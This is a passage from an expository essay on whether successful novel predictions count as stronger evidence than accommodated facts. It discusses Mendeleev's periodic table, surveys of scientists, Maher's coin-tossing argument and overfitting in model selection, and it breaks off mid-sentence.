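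Brush's evidence is a count of publications. References to the periodic law in journals rose sharply after the discovery of gallium, and Schindler notes that Barnes, too, takes the rise as support for predictivism. But of the 197 articles from 1871 to 1890 that mention the law, only 65 mention the confirmed predictions. Textbooks support Brush more strongly, since 43 out of 76 mention the predictions, including 24 out of 32 in the last five years of the period. Scerri and Worrall think it would be odd for authors to leave out the predictions if these had persuaded them to accept the law.

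Brush's own ranking of chemists' reasons for accepting the law doesn't sound like predictivism. He puts the fit with the known elements first, then Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights, and the new elements last. He reconciles this ranking with his exception by distinguishing the total weight of each kind of evidence from the weight of each item. A new element counted for more than a known one, he writes, "but not thirty-one times as much". Maher's argument requires roughly that ratio for two predictions to outweigh 62 accommodations.

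That seems about right, although the counts can't establish it. If over half the textbooks that discuss the law mention these three elements, they got far more attention than an average element. But a gap in a table that somebody later fills also makes an excellent story for students, and textbook writers may have included it for that reason. A single chemist could also give weight to both predictions and known facts. William Crookes wrote in 1877 that gallium showed the value of Mendeleev's theory, and that chemists should look out for the element we call germanium because of the light it would throw on the theory. In the same article he called the way that known families of elements fall into place "a powerful support".

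### Correcting the measurements

Schindler thinks that both sides have paid too little attention to predictions that contradicted accepted measurements, which Brush calls "contrapredictions". Chemists at the time calculated an element's atomic weight as

atomic weight = valence × equivalent weight

where the equivalent weight is the amount of the element that combines with one unit of hydrogen, and the valence is a whole number that expresses its combining power. They could measure the equivalent weight but had to infer the valence, and a wrong valence threw the atomic weight out by a large factor.

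Most chemists took uranium's valence to be 2 and its atomic weight to be 120, which would have put it between tin and antimony, where it did not belong. Mendeleev doubled the valence and got 240, which was correct to within a few units. For beryllium, chemists had settled on a valence of 3 and a weight of about 13.8, close to nitrogen, which it does not resemble. With a valence of 2, the weight drops to about 9.2, and beryllium fits between lithium and boron. Chemists argued over beryllium for years, until they made a gaseous compound of it and could determine its weight without relying on the table. Mendeleev thought this success was as important as the discovery of scandium.

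Even Mendeleev's prediction of gallium served partly to correct a measurement. Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured the element's density as 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre, but Mendeleev had predicted about 6. After learning of the prediction, Lecoq realized that sodium had contaminated his sample, and he then measured 5.9.

Schindler counts these corrections as predictions, because nobody knew beforehand whether Mendeleev was right. He concludes that predictions did have a special status in this case, because they showed that the order Mendeleev saw among the elements was real. Scerri and Worrall agree that the corrections mattered, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if correcting the weight of a familiar element counted as much as finding a new one, new elements were not special. The two sides largely agree about the chemists and differ over whether to classify a corrected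 fact as a new one. On the use-novel definition it clearly is new, since Mendeleev could not have fitted his table to a weight that nobody yet accepted.

Tellurium shows, though, that measurements can seem to confirm a prediction that is false. Its accepted atomic weight, 128, put it after iodine, at 127, but its chemistry puts it before iodine. Mendeleev therefore predicted a weight of about 125. Chemists measured it again and got between 124 and 126, as he had predicted, but those results were wrong. Tellurium really is heavier than iodine, and chemists later solved the problem by ordering the elements by atomic number. This looks very much like the situation Weinberg describes, in which the experimenter knows what the theorist expects.

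### The predictions that failed

Mendeleev made many other predictions, and perhaps most of them failed, depending on how you count. Of nine that the historian William Brock lists, five succeeded, including those of polonium and francium, and four failed. Mendeleev was also wrong about some properties of the elements he foresaw. For example, he expected gallium's melting point to lie between those of aluminium and indium, but it is about 30°C, well below both.

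Mendeleev's boldest failed prediction came in 1904, after chemists had discovered the noble gases. He decided that the ether, which was thought to carry light, must be a very light gas of the same family. To estimate its atomic weight, he calculated the ratios of the weights of xenon to krypton (1.56), krypton to argon (2.15) and argon to helium (9.5). Extending the series, he guessed a ratio of 23.6 for helium to the ether. Since helium's weight is 4, the ether's would be 4/23.6, or 0.17. He called the element newtonium and wrote that it seemed to him impossible to deny that elements lighter than hydrogen exist, though in fact there are none.

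Scerri and Worrall see this record as a reason to doubt that chemists were as confident about germanium as Maher describes. But they admit that many of the failures came to light only later, some much later, so chemists in 1882 could not have taken them into account. The failures are more useful for judging the reliability of Mendeleev's method, which anyone who has heard only of gallium, scandium and germanium will greatly overestimate.

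Some of Mendeleev's failed predictions count against him less than others. The three famous elements filled gaps with known elements on several sides, whereas newtonium lay off the end of the table, and Mendeleev reached it by extending a series of three numbers. Scerri and Worrall allow that there may be better reason to trust predictions that fill gaps. If so, his success with gallium gave more reason to expect success with germanium than with newtonium.

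### Asking scientists directly

Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, tried to avoid the difficulties of historical cases by running a survey. He asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, "What do you think is better evidence for a scientific theory?" They had to choose one of three answers, shown in random order.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers of science |
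|---|---|---|---|
| "New phenomena correctly predicted by a theory" | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| "Neither predicted nor known phenomena are better evidence; they count the same" | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| "Known phenomena explained by a theory" | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

The majority among natural scientists is slim. Even if the 214 had been a random sample, the true figure could easily be between 48% and 61%. They were volunteers, recruited through mailing lists, social media and heads of department, and Schindler grants that they may be more interested in such questions than the average scientist. The preference for new phenomena is clearer among the natural scientists who took a side. Nearly five of them preferred new phenomena for every one who preferred known ones, while among social scientists the ratio was less than two to one.

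Schindler offers two explanations for the social scientists' view of prediction. They may undervalue it, and their fields would be in better shape if they tried harder to make testable predictions. Or they may be realistic, because societies are so complicated that reliable predictions are rare. He doesn't choose between them. Either way, philosophers have usually looked for one answer that holds in every science, and have drawn their historical cases from physics and chemistry.

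A referee for the journal objected that respondents might have imagined that the new phenomena put the theory to a severe test, one it would probably fail if it were false, and that the known phenomena did not. In that case they were expressing a preference for severe tests, which people who reject predictivism can share. Schindler replies that the question contrasts new phenomena with known ones and includes nothing about severity, so there is little reason to interpret the answers that way.

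The referee seems to be right. People who answer a short, abstract question fill it in with typical examples, and in a typical example of a successful new prediction, the theory could easily have failed. The question doesn't specify that the old and new evidence are otherwise alike, or whether the theorist had used the known phenomena. Schindler left out the second detail on purpose, because one reason to prefer new phenomena is that they rule out an ad hoc fit, while with known phenomena it is often unclear whether the fit is ad hoc. (He had also replaced "accommodated" with "explained" after people in a pilot study found the technical word confusing.) So the answers show that many scientists like new predictions, but they don't show whether those scientists care about timing, use-novelty or severity.

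Schindler also concedes that scientists may not do what they say. Fresnel's judges apparently did not give novel predictions more weight, but they had a particular theory to examine, which someone answering a general question does not.

### Two doctors

Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, asked 101 members of the public a question much like the heir's choice of adviser. A patient describes his symptoms to a doctor, who thinks he has Ebrosis. The hospital gives everyone the same 20 tests, and the doctor correctly predicts that numbers 2, 7 and 11 will come back positive. A second doctor, who knows the symptoms and has already seen the test results, thinks the disease is Morinus. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how probable each disease was and how reliable each doctor was, and explained their ratings. Reversing the order of the doctors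 in half of the design made no detectable difference.

On average, participants rated the predicted diagnosis as more probable, but the effect was weak. One standard statistical test gave p = 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about seven times in a hundred if people had no preference. Another test, better suited to the uneven data, gave p = 0.019. Participants also thought the first doctor was more reliable, and this result was clearer, with p = 0.003 on both tests.

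People's explanations of their ratings of the diagnoses were more divided than the averages suggest: 29 people favored the prediction, 13 favored the accommodation, and 59 had no preference. Barnes says that many people would choose the adviser who made the predictions, but most people here had no preference. Thirty-nine of the 59 said that both doctors had the same evidence, or that only further tests could decide. It is unclear how many of them noticed the prediction but thought it irrelevant, and how many overlooked it.

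Those who did take sides gave reasons familiar to philosophers. Most of the 29 said the prediction showed knowledge or experience. Among the 13, several trusted a diagnosis more when it came after the results. Some suspected the first doctor of looking for confirmation of what he already believed, but they overlooked that the hospital ran all 20 tests regardless of what he thought.

The indifferent majority have a point if both diseases would make exactly those three tests positive, because then the results cannot tell the diseases apart. But participants had no way of knowing whether they would. There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests out of 20, so by naming the right three in advance, the first doctor gave good evidence that Ebrosis, or something very like it, produces that pattern. We know only that the second doctor thought Morinus compatible with results he had already seen.

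Because the two doctors give different diagnoses, the experiment is also a limited test of predictivism, which compares two people who reach the same theory by different routes. Strittmatter and colleagues recommend a version in which both doctors name the same disease. They also think their design may have understated the effect, because the first doctor's success could have made the test results look more significant for the second doctor too. They tested only one prediction, and scientists may be much more impressed by a series of them.

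### From attitudes to reasons

Schindler argues that if scientists do give novel predictions more weight, philosophers cannot dismiss this as mere opinion, because philosophers have cited scientists' attitudes in their historical cases for decades and because scientists have to weigh the evidence. Surveys and archives can show that a philosopher who claims to describe how science works is wrong about this.

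This kind of evidence is less able to show whether scientists are right to prefer novel predictions, because scientists accept theories for all sorts of reasons. Frank Sulloway studied 308 scientists whose positions on relativity before 1930 are on record and, as Brush reports, found a correlation of −0.47 between age and support for the theory. A scientist's age has no bearing on whether relativity is true, and the preference for novel predictions might be no more rational than the influence of age. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who helped to develop a classification of particles that predicted a new one, wrote that the theory would have been just as good if the particle had been discovered first. He attributed the excitement to human awe at a prophecy that comes true.

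Scerri and Worrall propose filtering out such feelings by considering only experts working in the field. This is reasonable as long as the historian picks the experts before checking how they weighed predictions. If she treats Compton's preference for predictions as vanity and Ne'eman's indifference as insight, she has used her own view of evidence to decide the answer before looking at the historical record.

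The survey gives little support to the idea that scientists learned their attitudes from experience. The philosophers, most of whom have never had to risk a research career on a theory, chose new predictions exactly as often as the natural scientists did. Attitudes learned from experience would be stronger evidence, because a physicist who has watched many theories succeed and fail might have noticed that the ones with novel successes tend to last, even if she can't say why.

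## Does a successful prediction show that a theory came from a reliable method?

In the paper that gave predictivism its name, Maher proposed an explanation for why theories that make successful novel predictions tend to keep succeeding. He argued that a correct prediction is evidence that the theorist has a reliable method for arriving at theories. If her method is reliable, we have a reason to believe whatever else her theory implies, including results that nobody has checked.

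### Ninety-nine tosses of a coin

The argument begins with a normal-looking coin whose tosses show no apparent pattern. On separate occasions, an experimenter asks two people for the results of 100 tosses. One of them, the reciter, has already watched 99 tosses. He reads back his record and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. The other, the caller, writes down all 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses then match her list, and her prediction for the 100th is also heads.

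The people Maher asked put the probability of being right about the last toss at about 1/2 for the reciter and close to 1 for the caller. They thought the reciter was guessing. Since nobody guesses 99 tosses correctly by luck, they thought the caller must have some way of knowing.

Both people have made the same claim, and the same 99 results support it. To get a difference between them, Maher brings the method into the formula:

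P(H | M_H and E and not O) > P(H | M_H and E and O)

H is the whole list of 100 results, and E is the first 99. M_H means that the person's method M produced H, and O means that the person used E as input to M. Choi remarks that a "method" here can be anything from reading the literature to having a dream.

To keep the proof short, Maher supposes that a method is either perfect or no better than picking hypotheses at random. A perfect method is certain to get the 99 tosses right, and a random one almost certain not to. If the method has the 99 results to copy, however, it will get them right whether it is perfect or random. So the caller's success is strong evidence that her method is perfect, while the reciter's is no evidence at all. The probability of the whole list is then

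r + (1 − r) × d

where r is the probability that the method is perfect, given everything we know, and d is the probability that the list is right about the remaining toss if the method is random. Raising r raises the total as long as d is less than 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher showed in 1990 that the result still holds if methods can have any degree of reliability in between.

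The proof needs several assumptions, and Maher explains how each can fail. We must be unsure whether the method is perfect or random, because someone who already knows learns nothing about it from a prediction. Whether a person saw the tosses must also be uninformative by itself. An experimenter could violate this by tossing the coin in advance and using a reciter only when the 100th toss was heads, in which case we should trust the reciter. Among lists that fit E, seeing E must not change how much more likely a perfect method is than a random one to produce this particular list. And a perfect method must be at least as likely as a random one to yield a prediction about E at all. Maher thinks scientific cases normally meet these conditions, but because the conditions can fail, his predictivism is local as well as weak.

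### Ten correct calls

Ninety-nine correct calls are so many that hardly anybody needs the formula, so take ten. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 has a perfect method and all the others guess. A guesser gets ten tosses right one time in 1,024. Out of 1,024,000 callers, then, the 1,024 with a perfect method all succeed, and so do about 999 of the guessers. The probability that a successful caller has a perfect method is 1,024/2,023, or about 0.51. If she has one, her next call will be right, and if she hasn't, it will be right half the time:

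0.506 + 0.494 × 0.5 = 0.753

After the reciter gives ten known results, the probability that he has a perfect method is still 0.001, and the probability that his next call is right is still 0.5005. So if advisers are like coin callers, the heir from Barnes's example would have good reason to choose the adviser who made the predictions. The earlier arithmetic treated the predictor and the accommodator alike because it left out their methods.

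This argument is as much about further success as about truth. Once the first 99 results are in, the list is true if and only if the next toss is heads, so its truth depends only on getting one more fact right. The argument doesn't require us to know what the caller believes about coins, or whether her beliefs are correct. Many philosophers of science had held that how a scientist finds a hypothesis has no bearing on whether to believe it, and Maher suspects that this is why they had missed the explanation.

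The figure of 0.51 depends heavily on the starting probability, though. If only one caller in a million has a perfect method, ten correct calls raise the probability to about 0.001, and it takes twenty to make it about even. Barnes gives the example of a stranger who claims to be psychic and correctly describes your future in detail, which he thinks would reasonably confirm that she is clairvoyant. It would have to be a very long description. (Arguments from a theory's success to its truth depend in the same way on how common true theories are, a difficulty that Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions.)

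Maher's argument also depends heavily on his assumption about who is willing to make predictions. He defends it for Mendeleev by saying that a bold prediction shows confidence, and that confidence is no sign of a bad method. But cranks often make predictions when cautious people would keep quiet. Suppose someone with a perfect method would agree to call tosses in public only one time in 100, whereas every guesser would agree. Then the probability that a caller who gets ten right has a perfect method is only about 0.01. That is still higher than the reciter's 0.001, but it gives little reason to trust her next call.

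### A coin that alternates

The philosopher Marc Lange replied to Maher in 2001 by changing the results of the tosses. In his version, the first 99 alternate strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. The caller has predicted all 99 and the reciter has watched them, and both say that the 100th will be tails. There seems to be little or no reason to trust one more than the other. Lange concludes that the difference in the original case was not between prediction and accommodation as such.

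According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own diagnosis uses Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction. This is a claim made of unrelated parts, such as "the sun is made of helium, 17 is a prime number, and 3 August 2017 was a Thursday", so finding one part true gives no reason to believe the others. When the reciter reads back an irregular series, we take it for an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct items give us no reason to believe the 100th. When the caller gets the same series right in advance, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the items, whereas in an alternating series anyone can see the connection.

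Lange thinks that scientists who fit theories to known facts tend to produce arbitrary combinations of claims. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electricity and light relied on the ether, but optical experiments detected no motion through it. Lorentz explained this by adding the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Evidence for one part of the combination did not support the other, which Lange thinks is essentially why Einstein rejected the combination as ad hoc.

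Maher's formula already allows for the alternating coin, so the case is less of a problem for him than it looks. The caller's advantage comes from a higher r, and r matters less as d approaches 1. Suppose that the pattern alone makes tails 0.99 probable on the next toss, even if the person's method is random. With the figures for ten calls, the caller's next call has a 0.995 probability of being right, and the reciter's has 0.990. The caller's success may still be good evidence that her method is reliable, but a reliable method can add almost nothing to the probability that her next call is right.

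Lange seems right that prediction matters most when we can't see whether a theory holds together. But his diagnosis helps less in judging the caller's next list. If she now writes one for a different coin, Maher's account gives us a reason to trust it. Learning that the items on her old list belong together gives us no such reason, unless we also learn something about how she found that out.

Worrall rejects both diagnoses in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). He argues that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own, on which what matters is whether the theorist needed the facts to construct the theory. In the coin example, this presumably means that the reciter needed each of the 99 results to fill in his list, so they aren't evidence for anything beyond themselves. That explains why we distrust the reciter, but to explain why we trust the caller, it seems we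 still have to mention some way she could have known the results in advance.

### Are theories like coin tosses?

Schindler, citing Harker (2006) in *Accommodation and Prediction*, doubts that such thought experiments are much use as evidence. One of his reasons is that coin tosses are inherently unpredictable, while the phenomena that scientific theories predict are not. We are amazed that anyone could have a method for predicting coin tosses, but we aren't amazed that a chemist has a method, and we want to know how good it is.

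The tosses are also independent of one another, which inflates the numbers. A guesser who gets nine right has no better chance of getting the tenth, but a false theory that correctly gives nine positions of a planet will very probably give the tenth. Suppose the caller's ten calls had to be either all right or all wrong, so that a guesser had an even chance of getting them all right. Ten successes would then raise the probability that the caller's method is perfect from 0.001 to only about 0.002. Successes of different kinds are closer to being independent, so ten of them are better evidence about a method than ten of the same kind.

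Maher thinks Mendeleev's case resembles the coin. Mendeleev looked for patterns in the properties of the elements, a method that chemists had a low opinion of. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, a leading chemist of the previous generation, had warned that numerical patterns among the elements are easy to find and that new measurements of atomic weight would disrupt them. When John Newlands presented a "Law of Octaves" to the Chemical Society in London in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order, and the Society's journal declined his paper. After Mendeleev's predictions came true, chemists took the search for patterns seriously. Physicists later used the same method to classify subatomic particles.

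The philosopher Colin Howson accepted that the caller's success supports her method, and derived this more simply than Maher had. But *Reply to Hudson* (Howson 2007) argues that Mendeleev's case is different because chemists had an actual theory to assess. Learning that the caller's method is reliable doesn't tell us how the coin will fall until we also see her list. A theory, by contrast, has the same consequences whoever proposed it and whatever they knew at the time. If those consequences would be improbable were the theory false, they support it equally whether the theorist predicted or accommodated them.

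This is right about a theory whose consequences are fixed and clear. The consequences of the periodic table were less definite in 1871, because Mendeleev had left gaps and changed accepted atomic weights to make the pattern work. Chemists had to judge whether he had used these freedoms well. His correct predictions were evidence about his judgment, which nobody could assess from the table alone.

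It is less clear which method the predictions were evidence for, because one can describe Mendeleev's method in several ways. If it was "looking for patterns in the elements", it also led him to predict newtonium, an element lighter than hydrogen that doesn't exist. The method has a much better record if it is described as "filling a gap that has known elements around it". Maher's argument requires a method that the theorist used before and will use again, but scientists, unlike people predicting coin tosses, seldom do exactly the same thing twice. A narrower description makes the record more relevant to the next prediction but leaves fewer cases in it.

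### The archer

Many people defend prediction with a shorter argument. They say that if a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, that explains why it fits, but if she didn't, only the theory's truth can explain the fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this fallacious, because what a theory implies is a matter of logic, which nothing about the theorist can explain. We do need to explain why she picked a theory that implies the fact when she might have picked one that doesn't.

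Roger White argued in 2003 that a successful prediction can be evidence that a theory came from a reliable method. A theorist may have picked a theory that fits the data because she designed it to fit, or because the way she chose it gave her a good chance of finding the truth. The fit is evidence that her method is reliable if we know she didn't design the theory to fit, but not if we know she did. White compares the theorist to an archer aiming at the truth. An archer who hits a distant target probably has good aim, but we learn nothing about his aim if he walked up and pushed the arrow in by hand.

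(This may be slightly unfair to accommodation. Any child can recite 99 tosses, but astronomers tried for decades to fit Mercury's orbit without spoiling the orbits of the other planets. Somebody who finds a tidy theory that fits difficult facts has shown some skill, even if she had the facts in front of her.)

So far this is close to Maher's account, but White goes further, arguing that some of the advantage of prediction would remain even for an observer who had all the evidence and background knowledge of the scientific community. A theorist's reliability depends on the accuracy of her instruments and senses, and on whether her principles for weighing evidence are good. Scientists can't observe these things directly. They can know every reading on a dial and still be unsure how far to trust the dial. A successful prediction is therefore still some evidence that the whole process works.

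White calls this a strong form of predictivism, which is a stretch if "strong" means that prediction is better in itself. Prediction is still a sign of reliability, and an observer who knew exactly how reliable the theorist was wouldn't need it. But nobody knows that, and if White is right, scientists can't replace the sign by doing more research, which makes it more useful in practice than weak predictivists usually suppose.

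### What the predictor knew

Barnes focuses on why a scientist endorses a theory. In his sense, she endorses it if she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the listener's own, and high enough that she would gain credit if its predictions came true. A fact is "endorsement-novel" for her if her grounds for endorsing the theory don't include observations of that fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes prediction a matter of degree, because a scientist who endorses a theory more strongly also predicts its consequences more strongly. A fact can be novel in this sense even if the theory is old and its inventor forgotten, because novelty depends on what the theory's supporters rely on now.

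Barnes sets out the argument with three characters. Peter endorses a theory without having observed a particular consequence of it, Alex endorses it partly because that consequence has been observed, and Eva has to decide how strongly to believe it. Suppose the theory is that water lies under the whole valley. Peter endorses it before anyone has drilled, while Alex endorses it only after someone has found water in a test well. Eva owns land further up the valley and wants to know whether to drill there.

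Eva learns something from Peter's endorsement before the drilling starts. If he is competent, he must have some reason to expect water, perhaps from the layers of rock, even if she couldn't follow it. When the drilling then hits water, this supports both the theory and Peter's way of reading the rocks. Alex may have had nothing to go on but the well, so Eva learns nothing about his reasons from its success. Barnes shows that Eva should believe the theory more in Peter's case under two fair comparisons. In one, the two men give the well the same weight but end up with different degrees of confidence, and in the other they are equally confident but give it different weights.

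Barnes shares Keynes's point about better grounds and adds that the prediction's success confirms those grounds. This matters for Eva, because a single wet hole is weak evidence about her own land, but a tested way of reading rocks may apply there too. It also makes Barnes's account easier to apply to science than Maher's, because we only have to decide whether the next prediction rests on the same reasons, not what counts as the same method.

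Eva could ask Peter for his reasons. If he has published them and she is a geologist, she can judge them herself, and the well then supports them whether or not Peter predicted it beforehand. The account therefore applies mainly to people who have to rely on the judgment of others. Barnes argues that scientists are very often in this position, and this seems right, since few of them could check the work of a colleague in another department.

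### Failures that nobody reports

All these arguments treat a success as evidence about the process that produced it, so they fail if the record leaves out that process's failures. Choi points out that a method's reliability, as Maher defines it, is the proportion of all the theories it has produced that are true. Somebody who sees only the true theories can think a method excellent even when most of the theories it produced are false.

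Suppose that a research group makes twenty predictions, each with one chance in ten of coming true by luck. Two come true, and the group publishes only those. A reader sees a record of two out of two, which luck would produce only one time in 100. The real record is two out of twenty, and luck would produce at least that many successes about 61% of the time. Both published predictions may be genuine, with dates to prove that they came before the results. Requiring use-novelty wouldn't solve the problem either, because the group could leave out its eighteen failures without fitting anything to the facts.

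Other people's failures also matter, though less obviously. Howson imagines a great many computers, each printing a different sequence of results. If there are enough of them, one is certain to match all 99 tosses, yet nobody would trust its next output, because we know that none of the computers can predict coin tosses. In the example of ten calls, by contrast, if one caller in 1,000 has a perfect method, a successful caller has one with a probability of 0.51, however many others tried and failed. When we don't know that proportion, the failures are our best evidence about it, and if they go unreported, we are likely to greatly overestimate it.

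Lange's test of whether a theory holds together can also fail when results are reported selectively. Choi gives an irregular series of 35 tosses from which a dishonest experimenter can drop 15, leaving 20 that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A reader who saw only those 20 would think the sequence was orderly and confidently expect the next toss to continue the pattern.

This can happen in real science without anyone being dishonest. Researchers often leave negative results unpublished, and journals prefer positive ones. Preregistration should help, because it leaves a public record of unpublished studies, but only if readers check the register as well as the journals. Ensinck and Lakens estimated in 2023, according to Choi, that nearly half of the preregistrations in one large repository remain unpublished, and that a quarter remain so because the researchers found no clear positive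 result.

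## Are theories fitted to known facts worse at predicting new ones?

Maher, White and Barnes value prediction for what it reveals about the theorist. Other predictivists think that shaping a theory to fit known facts tends to damage the theory itself, so that it does worse on new facts than a theory the scientist could have reached without using the known ones.

### Ad hoc hypotheses

The oldest form of this worry concerns ad hoc hypotheses. In ordinary English, an ad hoc hypothesis is just one that somebody invents for a particular purpose, which is no fault. Astronomers proposed Neptune only because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Popper therefore added a second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a conjecture is ad hoc if a scientist introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and it "cannot be tested independently". The Neptune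 hypothesis was not ad hoc in this sense, because astronomers could look for the planet with a telescope.

Popper had two objections to ad hoc hypotheses. The first was that they are circular, because the fact that the hypothesis explains is also the only evidence for it. This seems to be a mistake. A burglar may explain the footprints in a flower bed, and the footprints may be the only evidence of a burglar, but the reasoning isn't circular. His second objection was that science should aim for increasingly testable theories, and an ad hoc hypothesis adds nothing to test.

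An ad hoc hypothesis, as Popper defines it, can't make a theory's other predictions worse, because it has no consequences for them. It does harm by hiding that the theory got a fact wrong. Anyone who then counts that fact as a success for the theory will expect too much of its later predictions.

Zahar distinguished three ways in which a new version of a theory can be ad hoc:

- It has no novel consequences that the old version lacked. This is close to Popper's definition.
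- It has some, but nobody has verified any of them. Vulcan, the planet that Le Verrier proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, never got past this stage.
- It changes the auxiliary hypotheses in a way that goes against the guiding ideas of the research programme.

A hypothesis that is ad hoc in Zahar's second sense may not stay that way. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, the neutrino, because energy seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays. His proposal was ad hoc in this sense until physicists detected the particle in 1956.

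The idea that phlogiston has negative weight has a worse problem. Chemists proposed it because some substances gain weight when they burn. But if burning always releases phlogiston, everything that burns should get heavier, and a log leaves ash that weighs less than the log did. A chemist could reply that phlogiston has positive weight in wood and negative weight in metals. But then he could fit the theory to the result of any weighing, and he could not predict the result for a substance nobody had yet burned.

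Most of the scientists and philosophers in Schindler's survey thought ad hoc hypotheses less than ideal, but only a minority would always reject them. Respondents associated such hypotheses with a lack of independent tests and with too many adjustable parameters.

### Knowing the answer in advance

The philosopher Peter Lipton thought that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known facts, can make the theory worse even when it is still testable. A scientist who already has the fact knows what answer her theory must give, and she "does whatever it takes to get it". She may force the theory, or the auxiliary hypotheses she uses with it, into an unnatural shape, which Lipton called fudging. A scientist making a prediction isn't tempted to do this because she doesn't know which answer to aim for.

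Suppose a geologist wants to explain why a lava flow took 12 years to cool. Her calculation needs five auxiliary assumptions, such as the thickness of the flow and the rainfall, each with three defensible values. That gives 3⁵, or 243, versions of the calculation. If their results range from 5 to 20 years, one will almost certainly be about 12. She may not notice that she is choosing assumptions because they give the observed time. A reader of her paper sees five defensible assumptions and a result that matches the observation.

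Why can't the reader simply judge the theory as it stands? Lipton's answer is that the support a theory really has can differ from the support that people think it has. Someone who has spent a year getting a theory to fit may sincerely find the outcome natural. Her colleagues are less attached to it, but they see only the finished theory, and simplicity and coherence are hard to judge. Knowing that she had the answer beforehand gives them a reason to suspect a fudge that they can't see. Lipton thought that fudging makes a theory less unified and brings it closer to an arbitrary conjunction, an idea that Lange later developed. (Lipton denied that fudging has anything to do with ad hoc accommodation. Schindler finds this strange, since the two worries look so alike.)

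Phlogiston is a poor example for Lipton, because chemists could see what was wrong with negative weight without asking which facts the theory's proponents already knew. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, objects that Lipton gives no case in which a fudge fooled scientists. Syrjänen cites a 2017 warning from Shaw, an editor in management research, that authors who make up their hypotheses after seeing the results tend to produce contorted theories, with "telltale signs" that put reviewers off. This shows that reviewers catch some fudges, but an editor can't count the ones nobody noticed, which are the ones that worry Lipton.

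Syrjänen also argues that a fudged hypothesis will usually be too narrow to do much harm. His example, taken from the psychologist Mark Rubin, is the claim that prejudice raises self-esteem only among black women aged 50 or more. His argument is reasonable when the fudge adds exceptions to the hypothesis, but a fudge in the auxiliary assumptions, like the geologist's, leaves the central claim as broad as before.

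### Fitting the noise

Lipton said little about how to recognize a fudge or how much damage it does. Statisticians can be more exact about overfitting, a closely related fault.

If you hang 20 different weights from a spring and measure how far it stretches each time, your readings will contain small errors, which statisticians call noise. When you plot the readings, they will lie near a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its slope and its height. A wavy curve with nine can bend towards more of the points, so it will fit the readings better. But some of its bends will follow the errors, and those bends won't help predict the next 20 readings, which will have different errors. A good theory therefore almost never fits noisy data perfectly, and a suspiciously close fit suggests that the theory has been fitted partly to the noise.

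A curve can also be too simple. If the spring really does stiffen under heavy loads, a straight line will go on missing the heavy readings. So we need to know how much extra fit justifies an extra parameter. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave an answer in 1973, and Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied it to the philosophy of science in 1994:

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

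The log-likelihood measures fit. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given kind assigns to the data. The logarithm of a small probability is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. Suppose the two curves for the spring do as follows.

| Curve | Adjustable parameters | Log-likelihood | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −52 | −54 |
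| Wavy curve | 9 | −48 | −57 |

The wavy curve fits better by 4 units, so it makes the readings about 55 times as probable as the line does (e⁴ ≈ 55). But it has seven extra parameters, so it would have to fit better by more than 7 units to be worth choosing. We should therefore expect the line to predict the next 20 readings better, even though it fits the existing ones worse.

The deduction of one unit per parameter adds up two effects of half a unit each. With plenty of data, adjusting a parameter to the noise improves the fit to the old data by half a unit on average, compared with the best possible curve of that kind. It also pulls the fitted curve away from that best curve, which worsens the fit to new data by another half a unit on average.

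With little data, the deduction has to be larger. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give a version for small samples, which amounts to subtracting a further

k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. For the 20 readings, this takes another 0.35 from the line and another 9 from the wavy curve. The scores become about −54.4 and −66, so the line's lead grows from 3 units to nearly 12.

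You can also estimate predictive accuracy by cross-validation, without counting parameters. You leave out one data point, fit the curve to the rest, measure how far it misses the omitted point, and repeat this for every point. Steele and Werndl try this on six data points with two formulas. The formula with three adjustable parameters fits all six points more closely than the one with two. But it misses the omitted points by 19.0 on average, compared with 13.8 for the simpler formula.

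These methods are meant to achieve predictive accuracy, which is not the same as truth. *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober, 2002) describes predictive accuracy as the goal of model selection in Akaike's approach. Even if the spring's true behavior were wavy, the straight line could still predict better, because 20 noisy readings are too few to set nine parameters well.

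The wavy curve is worse at prediction than the line because it has too many parameters for so few data. Accommodation can't explain the difference, since both accommodate all 20 readings. Hitchcock and Sober therefore object to accommodation only when it is done without guarding against overfitting.

### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober use two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, to work out what this means for predictivism. Both end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing only the first part and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie sees all the data before proposing her theory, and fits the theory to all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hitchcock and Sober's answer, whose theory will be more accurate on the next batch of data depends on what else we know.

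If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. If their theories differ but we can calculate an Akaike score for each, we should compare the scores, and Penny's successful prediction gives us no further reason to prefer her theory.

Her success does add something when we don't know what the theories are, or how the two scientists arrived at them. Suppose that half of all scientists guard against overfitting. Theories from those who do predict a new batch well eight times in ten, and theories from those who don't, only twice in ten. After Penny's success, the probability that she guarded against overfitting rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Annie's theory would have fitted the data either way, so for her it stays at 0.5. The probability that Penny's theory will predict the next batch well is then

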